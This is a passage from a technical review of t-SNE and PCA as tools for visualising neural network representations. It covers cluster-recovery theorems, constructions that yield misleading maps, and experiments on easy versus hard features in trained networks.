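As long as the weights αh p(i, j) add up to less than 1, each point moves part of the way towards a weighted average of its cluster. Along any line, at least half of the cluster's points lie in one half of its width, say the left. Those points have some weight in every point's average, so even the rightmost point must move left by a fixed fraction of the width. Apart from the error, no point can leave the cluster's current range. The cluster therefore loses a fixed fraction of its width at every step, until it is about as small as the error.

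With 10,000 points and the common values α = 12 and h = 200, each point's weights add up to about 0.24. If these weights were spread evenly over the cluster, each step would reduce the cluster's width by 24%, and 20 steps would leave 0.4% of the original width.

Arora and colleagues tracked the average position of each cluster to show that two clusters do not shrink onto the same spot. Points in the same cluster pull on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cancel in the average, so only the weak forces between clusters can move that average. Random starting positions leave small gaps between the averages, and the clusters finish shrinking before those gaps can close.

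t-SNE avoids the limit of the equidistant-cluster calculation because early exaggeration makes the clusters much smaller than the gaps between them, and the plane has room for any number of clusters if they are small enough. A PCA plot reduces the gaps but leaves the clusters at full width.

The settings in the theorem are far from those people use. Arora and colleagues' theorem requires a multiplier well above k²√n ln n and well below n, for k clusters and n points. With ten clusters, no multiplier falls between these limits, even narrowly, unless the dataset has at least about 2.1 million points. Linderman and Steinerberger's shrinkage result is closer to practice, because it depends on the product of the multiplier and the step size. They estimate that the standard settings meet its conditions for datasets of up to roughly 20,000 points, and that the guaranteed shrinkage is slower for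 larger ones.

Both results also concern the map at the end of early exaggeration. In Linderman and Steinerberger's test on 10,000 images of the digits 0 to 5, with a multiplier of about 1,000 and a step size of about 1, that stage did essentially all the clustering, and the later steps rearranged the clusters. In the experiments with points on a sphere in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, the map changed considerably after that stage. The theorems thus explain how t-SNE can separate clusters but don't guarantee that any particular finished map is accurate.

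### Early exaggeration and spectral clustering

Linderman and Steinerberger noticed that, with a very large multiplier and a correspondingly small step size, repulsion disappears from the update. Each step then multiplies all the positions by the same matrix, built from the affinities. Repeated multiplication preserves patterns whose eigenvalue is 1 and shrinks those with smaller eigenvalues. If k clusters share no affinity, the matrix has k eigenvalues equal to 1, and the corresponding patterns are constant within each cluster. After many steps, only differences between clusters remain.

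Spectral clustering, an older technique, uses the same kind of eigenvectors to find groups in a network of linked points. Linderman and Steinerberger left open how closely t-SNE follows it outside this limit. According to *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE* (2024), Cai and Ma answered much of this question in 2022 by proving that early exaggeration and a spectral method become equivalent as datasets grow. They argued that for strongly clustered data, a program could skip early exaggeration and start from the spectral solution.

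PCA also relies on eigenvectors, but it computes them from the covariances between units and keeps only two. Early exaggeration in t-SNE relies on eigenvectors derived from the links between neighbouring inputs, and each axis of the map mixes all k cluster patterns. Two axes are then enough to tell k clusters apart, because no spread remains within each cluster.

Linderman and Steinerberger warn against using t-SNE and spectral clustering to confirm each other's results, since the connection between the two methods means both may find the same groups for the same reason.

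### Adding a constant to every squared distance

In many dimensions, it helps t-SNE that adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged. If d² becomes d² + c, the height of the Gaussian curve becomes

exp(−(d² + c) / 2σ²) = exp(−c / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The factor exp(−c / 2σ²) is the same for all neighbours of a given point, so it cancels between the numerator and denominator of the affinity. Each bandwidth therefore gives the same affinities and perplexity as before, and the search selects the same bandwidth. The rest of the algorithm uses only the affinities, so the map does not change either. Lee and Verleysen examined this property in 2011, and Bergam and colleagues later based several proofs on it.

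Noise in many dimensions adds almost exactly such a constant to every squared distance. Suppose 512 units each carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two inputs from the same cluster then averages 2 × 512 = 1,024, with a standard deviation of only 64 because the noise averages out over so many units. If another cluster's centre is at a distance of 20, the average squared distance to its members is 1,024 + 400 = 1,424.

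The unsquared distances are 32.0 within clusters and 37.7 between them, so the silhouette score is only about 0.15. The 1,024 shared by the squared distances cancels in the affinities, so t-SNE in effect compares 0 with 400, apart from fluctuations. The map can therefore show two distinct clusters even though their centres are closer together than the typical distance of 22.6 from a point to its own centre.

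Arora and colleagues used this pattern of distances to apply their theorem to Gaussian clusters. The squared gap between centres has to exceed the fluctuations, which grow as the square root of the number of dimensions, d, so the gap only has to grow as d^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The radius of a cluster grows faster, as d^(1/2). They contrast this with random linear projections, which need a gap on the scale of the radius.

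PCA handles noise better than a random projection does. Equal noise in every direction adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves their order unchanged, and a plot of two components contains the noise of only two dimensions. With two or three clusters and enough data, PCA would also find the gap in this example. Noise filtering therefore does not explain t-SNE's advantage over PCA. It lets t-SNE use all 512 dimensions without the noise problem that distance-preserving methods such as MDS have. The filtering can also produce false clusters.

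The cancellation requires similar noise in all clusters. Arora and colleagues studied two Gaussian clusters with the same centre but different spreads, which no linear projection can separate. If the outer cluster has 1.5 times the spread of the inner one, squared distances average 2 units within the inner cluster, 3.25 between the clusters and 4.5 within the outer cluster, so points in the outer cluster are on average closer to points in the inner cluster than to one another. They proved that t-SNE still gathers most of the inner cluster into a visible group, but they could guarantee nothing about the outer one.

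### Clustered data that break the conditions

Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, object that real datasets rarely meet the conditions of these theorems, and that t-SNE can hide clusters. They mapped five datasets of 58,000 to 11 million points, including sensor readings, forest radar profiles, biological cells and simulated particle collisions. None of the maps showed the main clusters. Three were single diamonds made of many small fragments, one was nearly a ball, and one was a tangle.

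On the three smallest datasets, Yang, Chen and Corander tried perplexities from 10 to 150, different tails for the map's affinity curve and two other optimisers. The clusters stayed hidden, even where an optimiser reached a lower loss. *Stochastic Cluster Embedding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had derived an alternative method from a generalised form of SNE. Its layouts showed clear clusters but scored worse on t-SNE's loss. Yang, Chen and Corander concluded that the problem was the loss itself, not how well the optimiser minimised it.

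Their evidence that the datasets contain clusters is weaker. They sorted the affinity matrix by cluster label and looked for blocks of high affinity along the diagonal. But points spread evenly over a square and labelled by quarter would produce such blocks too, because most points have their nearest neighbours in the same quarter. The blocks show that neighbours tend to share a label, which can happen without gaps between the groups. They also did not try keeping the exaggeration on to the end, although this had tightened the clusters in Böhm and colleagues' maps.

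Their check of the theorems' conditions is more convincing. Linderman and Steinerberger's main theorem requires every pair of points within a cluster to have at least a tenth of the affinity it would have if each point's affinity were spread evenly over its cluster. At a perplexity of 30, 65% of within-cluster pairs in MNIST did not meet this requirement, nor did 83% to 91% in the three smaller datasets with failed maps. None of the datasets they checked met both of Arora and colleagues' conditions at any setting.

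Linderman and Steinerberger noted that their proof only needs each point to have enough affinity with slightly more than half of its cluster. Some small datasets meet this weaker condition, but MNIST does not. Each point has at most 90 neighbours and there are about 7,000 images of each digit, so most pairs of images of the same digit have no affinity.

Yet t-SNE separates the MNIST digits well. The conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary, perhaps because, as in spectral clustering, two distant members of a cluster need no direct link if a chain of neighbours connects them. The attractive forces then take longer to spread through the cluster, and a long or thinly connected one may break into pieces before it contracts. This could explain the fragments in Yang and colleagues' maps. *EmbedOR* (2025) adjusts the distances for curvature before running t-SNE, to try to improve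 maps of clusters that are neither spherical nor well separated.

Yang and colleagues tested pixels and other measurements, not the representations of trained networks. The last layer of a classifier should come closer to meeting the theorems' conditions, because neural collapse makes its clusters compact and nearly equidistant. Earlier layers, where classes still overlap, may not meet them. If a t-SNE map of such a layer shows no clusters, the network may still separate the groups. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the representations, is a better test of whether it does.

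## Theory: what a t-SNE map cannot establish

The recovery theorems show that if clusters are well separated in the data, t-SNE separates them in the map. An analyst has to reason in the opposite direction, from clusters in the map to representations that cannot be viewed directly. Several recent theorems show that the map's clusters guarantee little about the representations, even when t-SNE has minimised its loss perfectly.

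### The same map from strong and weak clusters

Bergam and colleagues proved that one cannot tell from a t-SNE map how strongly the data are clustered. If a dataset has a positive silhouette score for some grouping, then for any smaller positive score there is another dataset of the same size with that score and exactly the same t-SNE maps. The result holds at every perplexity and covers every layout at which the gradient is zero, including the one with the lowest loss.

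The proof relies on the fact that adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged. Suppose any two points in the same group are 1 unit apart and any two points in different groups are 3 units apart. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance turns 1 into 101 and 9 into 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. The score drops to 0.04, but the map stays the same.

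Points with these new distances always exist. We can construct them by giving each point its own extra axis, on which it has the value √50 and every other point has 0. Any two points then differ by √50 on two of the new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. The original coordinates don't change, so any weighted sum of them that separated the groups before still does. The map therefore does not show how large the gap is relative to the spread, but the gap exists in both datasets.

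Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for a dataset of 2,638 biological cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor had far weaker clusters by silhouette score, but its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the original dataset's map.

An exact impostor needs nearly as many dimensions as it has points. A 512-unit layer can therefore hold one of at most 513 points, far fewer than most maps show. But independent noise in every unit has nearly the same effect. The 512-unit example in the previous section had a silhouette score of only about 0.15, yet t-SNE could show its clusters as distinct. Running PCA first removes the exact equality, but when Bergam and colleagues tried this on two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, data with very different separation still gave similar maps.

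### Similar data, different maps

Adding a large enough constant makes any dataset nearly equidistant. In the example, if the constant were 10,000 instead of 100, the distances within groups and between groups would differ by only 0.04%.

Bergam and colleagues used this to prove that almost identical datasets can give completely different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce for a given number of points, such as one with ten clusters and one with a single ring, there are two datasets that produce them and whose corresponding squared distances agree to within 1%, or any other tolerance. To construct these datasets, they take one that produces each map, add a large constant to all its squared distances, and rescale it until every distance is close to 1. Both datasets are then almost the same set of equidistant points, but they still produce the original two maps.

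They demonstrated this with 200 equidistant points. Carefully chosen changes of about 1% in the squared distances produced strikingly different layouts.

When distances are nearly equal, the layout depends entirely on small differences between them. Those differences may reflect something the network has learned or chance variation in the sample. One way to find out is to map new inputs and check whether the same kinds group together again.

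### One point that erases two clusters

Bergam and colleagues also drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. They then added one point at the mean of the data, and the clusters vanished from the map. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

The PCA plot barely changed because a point at the mean becomes a vector of zeros after centring. It therefore adds nothing to the covariances and doesn't change the principal directions.

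In t-SNE, the added mean becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, two points in the same cluster have a squared distance of about 4,000, because both are noisy. The mean has almost no noise, so its squared distance from each point is about 2,000, plus a little for the gap between the clusters.

This distorts the search for a bandwidth. At a perplexity of 30, a point can meet the target with about 55% of its affinity on the added point and the other 45% spread almost evenly over the remaining 399, regardless of cluster. Without the added point, the search would have to narrow the Gaussian until it covered about 30 neighbours, most of them from the same cluster.

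The corresponding theorem covers only a perplexity of 1, at which all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour. In that case, adding one point to a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 can give it the same t-SNE maps as a set of equidistant points. The evidence for ordinary perplexities is experimental.

Part of that evidence comes from RoBERTa, a language model that Bergam and colleagues used to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They then added 220 artificial points, making each one by averaging the centre of a large cluster with ten random articles so that it linked articles on different topics. Adding these points halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the map. A real collection is unlikely to contain so many points in such damaging positions, and an analyst can look for such points by counting how often each input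 appears among other inputs' nearest neighbours.

### Outliers

Points far from all the others cause the opposite problem, because t-SNE hides them. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by taking the width of the widest empty strip between it and the remaining points, then dividing by the diameter of those points, or by 1 if the diameter is smaller. This ratio has no upper limit in the original data. They proved that in a t-SNE map of a large dataset it cannot exceed about 3.27 at any layout where the gradient is zero, whatever the data and the perplexity.

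The limit exists because averaging the affinities keeps even the most remote point's original affinities from vanishing. Its affinities in the map shrink roughly with the square of its distance from the other points. If the point lies too far out in the map, its map affinities fall below its original ones, and attraction pulls it back.

In practice, the maps rarely reached even 0.2 on this measure. One test used 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. The PCA plot separated most of the frauds from the ordinary records, while t-SNE mixed them in. A t-SNE map could likewise place an input with a very unusual network representation at the edge of an ordinary cluster.

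This can also be an advantage. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles did not damage the topic clusters in the t-SNE map. When Bergam and colleagues added 100 outliers to two Gaussian clusters, the outliers dominated the layout of the PCA plot, but t-SNE placed them around the clusters.

### Cluster sizes, distances and random clumps

t-SNE maps of ordinary data can also mislead. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) uses small artificial datasets to show which features of a map are unreliable.

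"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" shows two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, that appear about the same size in a t-SNE map. Because each point has its own bandwidth, t-SNE expands dense groups and contracts sparse ones. A tight cluster in a map is therefore not evidence that the network represents those inputs more uniformly.

Distances between clusters in a t-SNE map are also unreliable. In a dataset of three clusters with 50 points each, one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another pair. The map showed this difference at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equidistant. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested gave a good result. The right setting depends on the number of points in each cluster, which an analyst exploring an unfamiliar network does not know.

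A t-SNE map can also show clusters in pure noise. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed clumps, because each point had only about two effective neighbours and the algorithm pulled together points that happened to be slightly closer than average. At a perplexity of 30, the map spread the points evenly. Wattenberg and colleagues considered this more accurate than any linear projection, because points from such a distribution lie at roughly equal spacings near the surface of a sphere.

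Raising the perplexity is therefore a useful test, but a real cluster can also disappear if it is much smaller than the perplexity.

Shapes in a t-SNE map also need careful interpretation. In another example, the data had 50 dimensions, and a compact group of 75 points sat inside a group of 75 points that was 50 times as spread out. At a perplexity of 50, t-SNE drew the outer group as a ring. The ring correctly showed that the outer points were all about equally far from the inner group, but a reader could easily mistake it for a one-dimensional loop in the data.

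### Breaks in continuous data

t-SNE can also split data that form a single connected piece. Haridas and Murray mapped 2,000 points from a straight line at a perplexity of 5. Both a random start and a PCA start broke the line into many pieces, and the breaks fell in different places. In a similar test with a square grid of 400 points, two of nine random starts twisted the grid into two well-separated parts.

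For the line, they compared the loss of each map with that of a straight line. With a constant left out, both broken maps scored about −5.48 and the straight line −1.12, where lower is better. But they had not adjusted the length of the straight line to minimise the loss. If the points are evenly spaced, a straight line with neighbours one unit apart scores about −5.7 by the same formula, which is better than either broken map. In that case, the breaks are a failure of optimisation, because the program did not find the better, unbroken layout.

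Haridas and Murray suggest how a program can get stuck in this way. Suppose the starting layout has a symmetry, such as one where reflecting the grid from top to bottom corresponds to rotating the map by 180 degrees. They proved that exact gradient descent preserves this symmetry at every step, so it can never undo the twist. Different symmetries lead to different final layouts, which is how they get infinitely many layouts for perfectly round data, if their two conjectures hold.

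Practical programs are less constrained. In a test on 1,000 points from a circle, exact gradient descent kept an artificial symmetry and reached a score of −3.93. openTSNE, whose approximations disturb the symmetry, reached about −4.3. Haridas and Murray leave open whether the symmetric layouts are stable, so we don't know how often real runs end in one.

When the data have more dimensions than the map, breaks in the map may lower the loss. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (Calder, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the loss as the number of points grows and the bandwidths shrink. It assumes that the data fill a bounded region with a density that changes gradually and never falls to zero, so the data contain no gaps. For smooth maps, the loss then approaches a formula with an attraction part, which depends on the logarithm of how much the map stretches each neighbourhood,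 and a repulsion part, which falls as the points spread out.

Because of the logarithm, tearing neighbours apart in the map adds little to the loss. Two neighbours placed 10 units apart contribute ln(1 + 10²) = 4.6 to the attraction part, before weighting by their affinity. At 100 units apart, they contribute 9.2, only twice as much. In SNE, the contribution is the squared distance, so it rises from 100 to 10,000. In a large dataset, any one tear separates only a small share of neighbouring pairs, and it makes room for other points to spread out.

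Calder and colleagues proved that the limiting formula has no lowest value when the map has fewer dimensions than the data. As one cuts the data into more and more strips and lays them side by side, the attraction part stays bounded while the repulsion part keeps falling. A finite dataset allows only a limited number of cuts, so the theorem does not predict how many breaks a real map will have.

When the data and the map are both one-dimensional, by contrast, the formula has a single best smooth map, although maps with extra jumps can score equally well. In a test with 2,500 points, random starts produced many jumps and ended with a clearly higher loss than a start near the smooth solution. This agrees with the calculation for the broken line.

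Because t-SNE penalizes long distances only weakly, it can split a continuous range as well as pull clusters apart. If a network represents an object's angle as a continuous quantity, the map may still show several clusters, which need not correspond to distinct categories.

### What a flat page has no room for

Some errors would remain even with a better loss and a perfect optimiser. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) considered every possible method for drawing a neighbour graph, which links neighbouring points. In a faithful map, all neighbours lie closer together than some cut-off distance, and all other pairs lie at least that far apart. The paper also considered a looser version, in which other pairs may be somewhat closer than the cut-off.

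Suppose an input has 20 neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. An accurate map would have to place all 20 within the cut-off distance of that input but farther than that from each other. In two dimensions, at most five points can meet both conditions, so any two-dimensional map must place some neighbours too far apart or some non-neighbours too close together.

Snoeck and colleagues proved that, for almost all neighbour graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points. This also holds for maps in curved spaces and for the looser version. Random graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours need almost as many dimensions. Clear clusters usually do not remove the problem.

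These results describe how the minimum dimension grows, and the formulas can be weak for datasets of ordinary size. For 10,000 points with 90 neighbours each, the formula for sparse graphs gives a minimum of only about 1.5 dimensions. A flat page counts as 3 by the measure of dimension used in these results, so the formula does not rule out a flat map. In a randomly linked graph, a point's neighbours are seldom neighbours of one another, so the packing argument does rule out a flat map.

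Real neighbour graphs are not random. If the representations lie near a gently curved sheet, the neighbours of a point are often neighbours of each other, and a flat map can show most of these neighbours correctly. Snoeck and colleagues also point out that their results concern individual neighbourhoods, so they do not contradict Arora and colleagues' theorem about whole clusters.

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* illustrates the difference with 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. t-SNE separated the caps correctly. But when the points were coloured by another coordinate, the colours were mixed within each cluster, so the map showed almost nothing about how the points were arranged inside each cap.

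The same paper shows that when more than three points are exactly equidistant, the flat map with the lowest loss places them all at a single point. Their affinities are all equal, and the affinities in a flat map can all be equal only if the points coincide. For random points on a sphere in very many dimensions, the best layout places nearly all of them in a tiny region. This result assumes one fixed bandwidth for all points. With the usual perplexity of 30, t-SNE narrows the bandwidths until small differences between distances matter, which weakens the collapse. In the experiments, the final map became noticeably smaller at 100,000 dimensions but not at 20.

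### Worst cases and real representations

Many of these datasets were constructed to produce misleading maps, and real representations may not resemble them. The theorems about impostors and nearly equidistant data prove that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common. Only the limit on outliers applies to every dataset.

Some evidence suggests that real representations can be easier for t-SNE to map faithfully. The late layers of a well-trained classifier often have compact clusters, which suit t-SNE. The BBC articles grouped by topic before Bergam and colleagues added their artificial points. But the researchers already knew the groups in these cases, so they provide little evidence about an unfamiliar cluster in an unfamiliar layer.

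Bergam and colleagues argue that many high-dimensional datasets are close to equidistant, the condition under which t-SNE is least stable, but they do not measure this for the layers of trained networks. How close a layer's activations are to equidistant depends on how many directions they vary in, not on how many units the layer has. If the activations of a 512-unit layer are Gaussian and vary equally in all 512 directions, squared distances typically differ from their average by about 6%. If they vary equally in only 10 directions, squared distances differ from their average by about 45%, and a 1% change in them matters much less.

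An analyst can therefore check how close a layer comes to the worst case by looking at the spread of its original distances. Comparing the silhouette score of the representations with that of the map also shows how much t-SNE has widened the gaps. If the score is high only in the map, the groups may still be real, as in the 512-unit example, but their apparent separation comes largely from t-SNE.

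## Controlled experiments: networks trained on known features

Researchers can check whether a map is accurate only if they know which features the network represents. Lampinen and colleagues chose the features themselves. They trained networks to output several statistically independent properties of each input and checked the outputs on unseen inputs. Each feature determined one output, so if one feature is easier to see than another in a plot, the cause is how the network represents it or how the plotting method works, not how much the network uses it.

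### One easy feature and one hard feature

Their basic network, already described, has an easy feature, the value of one digit, and a hard feature, whether four other digits have an odd sum. It has four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and they trained it on 4,096 examples. The paper's main text lists 32 input digits, but its appendix lists 64, with four copies of the easy feature's digit so that both features depended on four inputs. The copies slightly increased the easy feature's advantage, but the pattern was the same with a single digit.

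*Representation biases*, the 2025 follow-up, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the network's penultimate layer, the 64 activations from which it computes its outputs. The hard feature explained only around 5%, although the network learned both features perfectly.

The network learned the easy feature almost at once. A linear classifier could read it from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy even before the network was trained. But learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew most while the network was learning the hard feature.

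Lampinen and colleagues examined all 64 units in one network and found that those carrying the most information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one, so looking at single units would not have helped much.

These percentages can be converted into distances. When a feature has two equally common values, the average representation for each value lies half the gap between them away from the overall average, so the variance explained is a quarter of the squared gap. The tenfold difference in variance explained therefore means that, in this network, the average representations for the easy feature's two values were roughly three times as far apart as those for the hard feature.

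### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

The gap in variance between easy and hard features may come from the order in which networks learn them. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy feature. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature soon overtook the hard one. Training on the easy feature first changed almost nothing, since networks learn it first anyway.

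Another cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in many ways. Suppose one unit counts how many of the four relevant digits are 1, a natural step towards deciding whether their sum is odd. The average count is 2 whether the sum is even or odd, so the hard feature explains none of this unit's variance, even though the network may need the unit to compute that feature.

To include such intermediate steps, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all 16 patterns of the four digits explained together. Any function of those digits is a weighted sum of indicators for the 16 patterns, so this measure captures every way of encoding the hard feature that doesn't mix in other inputs. When the network had learned both features at the same time, the easy feature still explained far more variance. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases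 the 16 patterns explained slightly more. Accounting for the gap therefore required both the intermediate steps and the order in which the network learned the features.

Even when the easy and hard features have equal total variance, a plot of the top principal components may miss the hard one. The easy feature's variance lies along one direction, while differences among the 16 patterns that encode the hard feature can span up to 15, so each of those directions may hold too little variance to reach the top components.

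A feature's frequency also matters. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. In each pair, one feature was present in half the examples and the other in only 10%. The networks output all four perfectly, but the rarer feature of each pair explained less variance.

Part of this result follows from how variance is calculated. A feature present in a share p of inputs, with a gap g between its two average representations, contributes p(1 − p)g² to the variance. That is 0.25g² for a share of 50% and 0.09g² for 10%, so the rare feature would contribute 64% less even if the gap were the same. Lampinen and colleagues do not distinguish this effect from a change in the gap. The distinction matters for t-SNE because it depends on distances between neighbours, so a rare group separated from the other inputs by a wide gap can form its own cluster in the map while contributing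 little to the top principal components.

The advantage of easy features is common but not universal. It was larger in deeper networks and hardly depended on their width. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reversed the advantage in some fully trained networks, depending on the optimiser. The easy feature still dominated earlier in training.

In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that the model output earlier in a sequence tended to explain more variance. Features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject of a sentence, also tended to explain more variance than features with few, such as whether that noun was singular or plural. The ResNets that favoured shape over colour switched to favouring colour and texture when the images contained two extra objects and each feature had only two values. An analyst would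 have trouble predicting all these effects in an unfamiliar network.

### The hard feature in component plots and t-SNE maps

Lampinen and colleagues compared the two kinds of plot by training networks on the hard feature together with one to four easy features. They then plotted the first six principal components of each network's penultimate layer and made a t-SNE map of the same representations.

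With one easy feature, the hard feature separated along the third component. Each additional easy feature pushed it back one component, to the fourth, fifth and then sixth. The easy features occupied all the earlier components. Lampinen and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that a single easy feature took up two components, since one would have been enough.

The t-SNE maps showed the hard feature more readily than the linear projections did. With few easy features, the map had a clear cluster for each combination of easy and hard values, and a viewer could see the hard feature without searching through further components. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to t-SNE's nonlinearity and its focus on neighbours. The advantage shrank as they added easy features. With four easy features, they judged that a viewer could hardly tell that the hard feature separated most of the clusters unless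 the plot marked its values with different shapes.

This comparison covers only the top components, not all linear projections. The network's answer about the hard feature depends on a weighted sum of the 64 activations, so a plot with that sum as its axis would separate the feature's two values perfectly, however many easy features there were. With one easy feature, the third component alone also separated them. t-SNE's practical advantage is that it showed the separation in one picture, without labels and without the analyst having to know which axis to plot.

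A viewer also cannot tell from a visible gap which feature causes it. Suppose an analyst looking at the map with one easy feature knows only about that feature and colours the points by it. Each colour forms two clusters, so the network apparently represents something else with two values. Colouring the map by each of the remaining digits in turn would not reveal what it is, because whether the sum of four random digits is odd is statistically independent of any three of them. A computer could test all 31,465 possible sets of four from the 31 remaining digits, but only if the analyst already suspected that the feature was the parity of four digits.

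With four easy features, the analyst also has to notice that a feature is missing. The easy features have 16 combinations of values, and the hard feature splits each combination in two. An analyst who knows the easy features could count 32 clusters instead of 16 and infer that another feature exists, but one without labels would have no reason to expect 16. Because t-SNE sometimes splits continuous groups, even the analyst who expects 16 would need to check that the split reappears in other runs and lies in a similar direction of the original space for each combination.

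### An illustration with unequal gaps

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how additional easy features can blur the hard one in a t-SNE map. Suppose the two values of each easy feature are separated by a squared distance of 10 and those of the hard feature by a squared distance of 1, with all the gaps at right angles. Within each cluster, the points also vary in ten other directions, with a variance of 0.1 in each. With one easy feature, that feature accounts for 67% of the variance and the hard feature for 7%, close to the measured values.

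If 1,000 points are divided evenly among all the combinations of feature values, one easy feature gives 4 clusters of 250 points, and four easy features give 32 clusters of about 31. The gaps are unchanged, but each cluster has far fewer points.

At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE sets the width of each point's Gaussian to give the point about 30 effective neighbours. A cluster of 250 has more than enough points for this. In a cluster of 31, each point has only 30 others, and they would count as 30 effective neighbours only if their affinities were exactly equal. Because some are closer than others, t-SNE widens the Gaussian until the point also has neighbours outside its cluster.

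The Gaussian that t-SNE centers on each point reaches across the smallest gap first. With four easy features, the Gaussian for a typical point is wide enough that a difference in the hard feature multiplies the affinity between two points by about 0.2. A difference in an easy feature adds ten times as much squared distance, so it multiplies the affinity by 0.2¹⁰, or about one ten-millionth. Almost all the affinity outside a point's own cluster therefore goes to points that differ from it only in the hard feature.

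| Easy features | Clusters | Points per cluster | Approximate share of affinity to points with the same hard value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 250 | 99% |
| 2 | 8 | 125 | 98% |
| 3 | 16 | 62 or 63 | 93% |
| 4 | 32 | 31 or 32 | 83% |
| 10 | 2,048 | fewer than 1 | 55% |

With four easy features, the two halves of each easy combination attract each other, so they are likely to lie side by side or partly merge, while the gaps between different easy combinations stay clear. With ten easy features, there are more combinations than points, so most of a point's neighbours differ from it in at least one easy feature, and the hard feature barely affects which points are neighbours. A share of 50% would mean that the hard feature had no effect.

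In these data, PCA always places the hard feature in the first component after the easy ones, because the variance along its direction is 0.25, compared with 2.5 for each easy feature and 0.1 for each noise direction. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the hard feature came one component later because the easy features took up an extra component. With ten easy features, the eleventh component would show the hard feature clearly, while the t-SNE map would hardly show it. t-SNE's advantage over the top two components therefore does not extend to every component.

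Whether t-SNE loses the hard feature depends on the number of points and the perplexity as well as on the network. With four easy features and a perplexity of 10, only about 4% of the affinity would cross the hard gap, instead of 17%. With 10,000 points and a perplexity of 30, less than 1% would. Lampinen and colleagues do not report the perplexity or the number of points in their maps, so it is unclear whether this mechanism explains what they saw. Their description suggests that the clusters were still visible and that the main difficulty was working out what separated them.

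No single perplexity suits clusters of very different sizes. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) includes an example with eight known classes, in which a perplexity of 30 split classes into several pieces. For the class with the worst result, the paper's method suggested a perplexity of at least 1,331. The paper tried two values for that class, but at the larger one, three other classes were no longer well separated.

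Changing the curve that t-SNE uses in the map can also bring out small gaps. *Heavy-tailed kernels reveal a finer cluster structure in t-SNE visualisations* (2019) reports that a curve with an even heavier tail shows finer clusters. But such a curve can make random clumps look perfectly separated, so an analyst who uses it to search for a hidden feature has to test any clusters that appear.

### Whether the network uses the hard feature

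The basic network uses the hard feature even though it accounts for only 5% of the variance. Moving the representations along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's output for that feature. The same method worked for the easy feature but took larger moves, because the easy feature's two values lie farther apart.

The accuracy tests support the same conclusion. The network needed four components for the hard feature, one more than the plots suggest for a single easy feature, perhaps because the ranking varies between training runs. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the top components instead of keeping them, the network lost the easy feature first.

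An analyst who relies on the top components may therefore misjudge what a network can do. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small transformers that predict closing brackets. The training data contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network matches a closing bracket to its opening one by comparing vectors called keys and queries, which determine which earlier symbols it attends to. Friedman and colleagues replaced these vectors with their projections onto a few leading directions, found by a method closely related to PCA.

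With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures, but its predictions differed considerably on unfamiliar ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. With eight directions, it still failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original got right. The leading directions appeared to capture coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but to miss finer ones that the network needed for harder inputs.

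Friedman and colleagues found the same problem with clustering as with linear methods. They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster, and this simplification was also less accurate on unfamiliar structures. Clusters can therefore describe a network well on the inputs used to find them and still leave out distinctions that the network makes within each cluster.

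Larger transformers trained to complete Java code showed a similar gap when tested on other programming languages. The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one component of a network reduced its agreement with the original network on such words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for other languages. Nesting code more deeply than in the training data made no noticeable difference in these transformers.

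Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations. The leading directions came from a sample of training inputs, and might have been different if the sample had included unfamiliar inputs. Alternatively, the features the network needs for harder inputs may be too weakly represented to appear in the leading directions, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. The results do not show which explanation is right, but an analyst can reduce the first problem by plotting a wider range of inputs.

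Researchers have to find a feature before they can intervene on it. *Representation biases* points out that they usually do this with tools such as PCA, regression and clustering, so they never test features that these tools miss. A strong intervention on one feature can also override the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause. The paper warns of a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field concentrates on the features that are easiest to detect. It recommends describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for the representations that account for each part of it.

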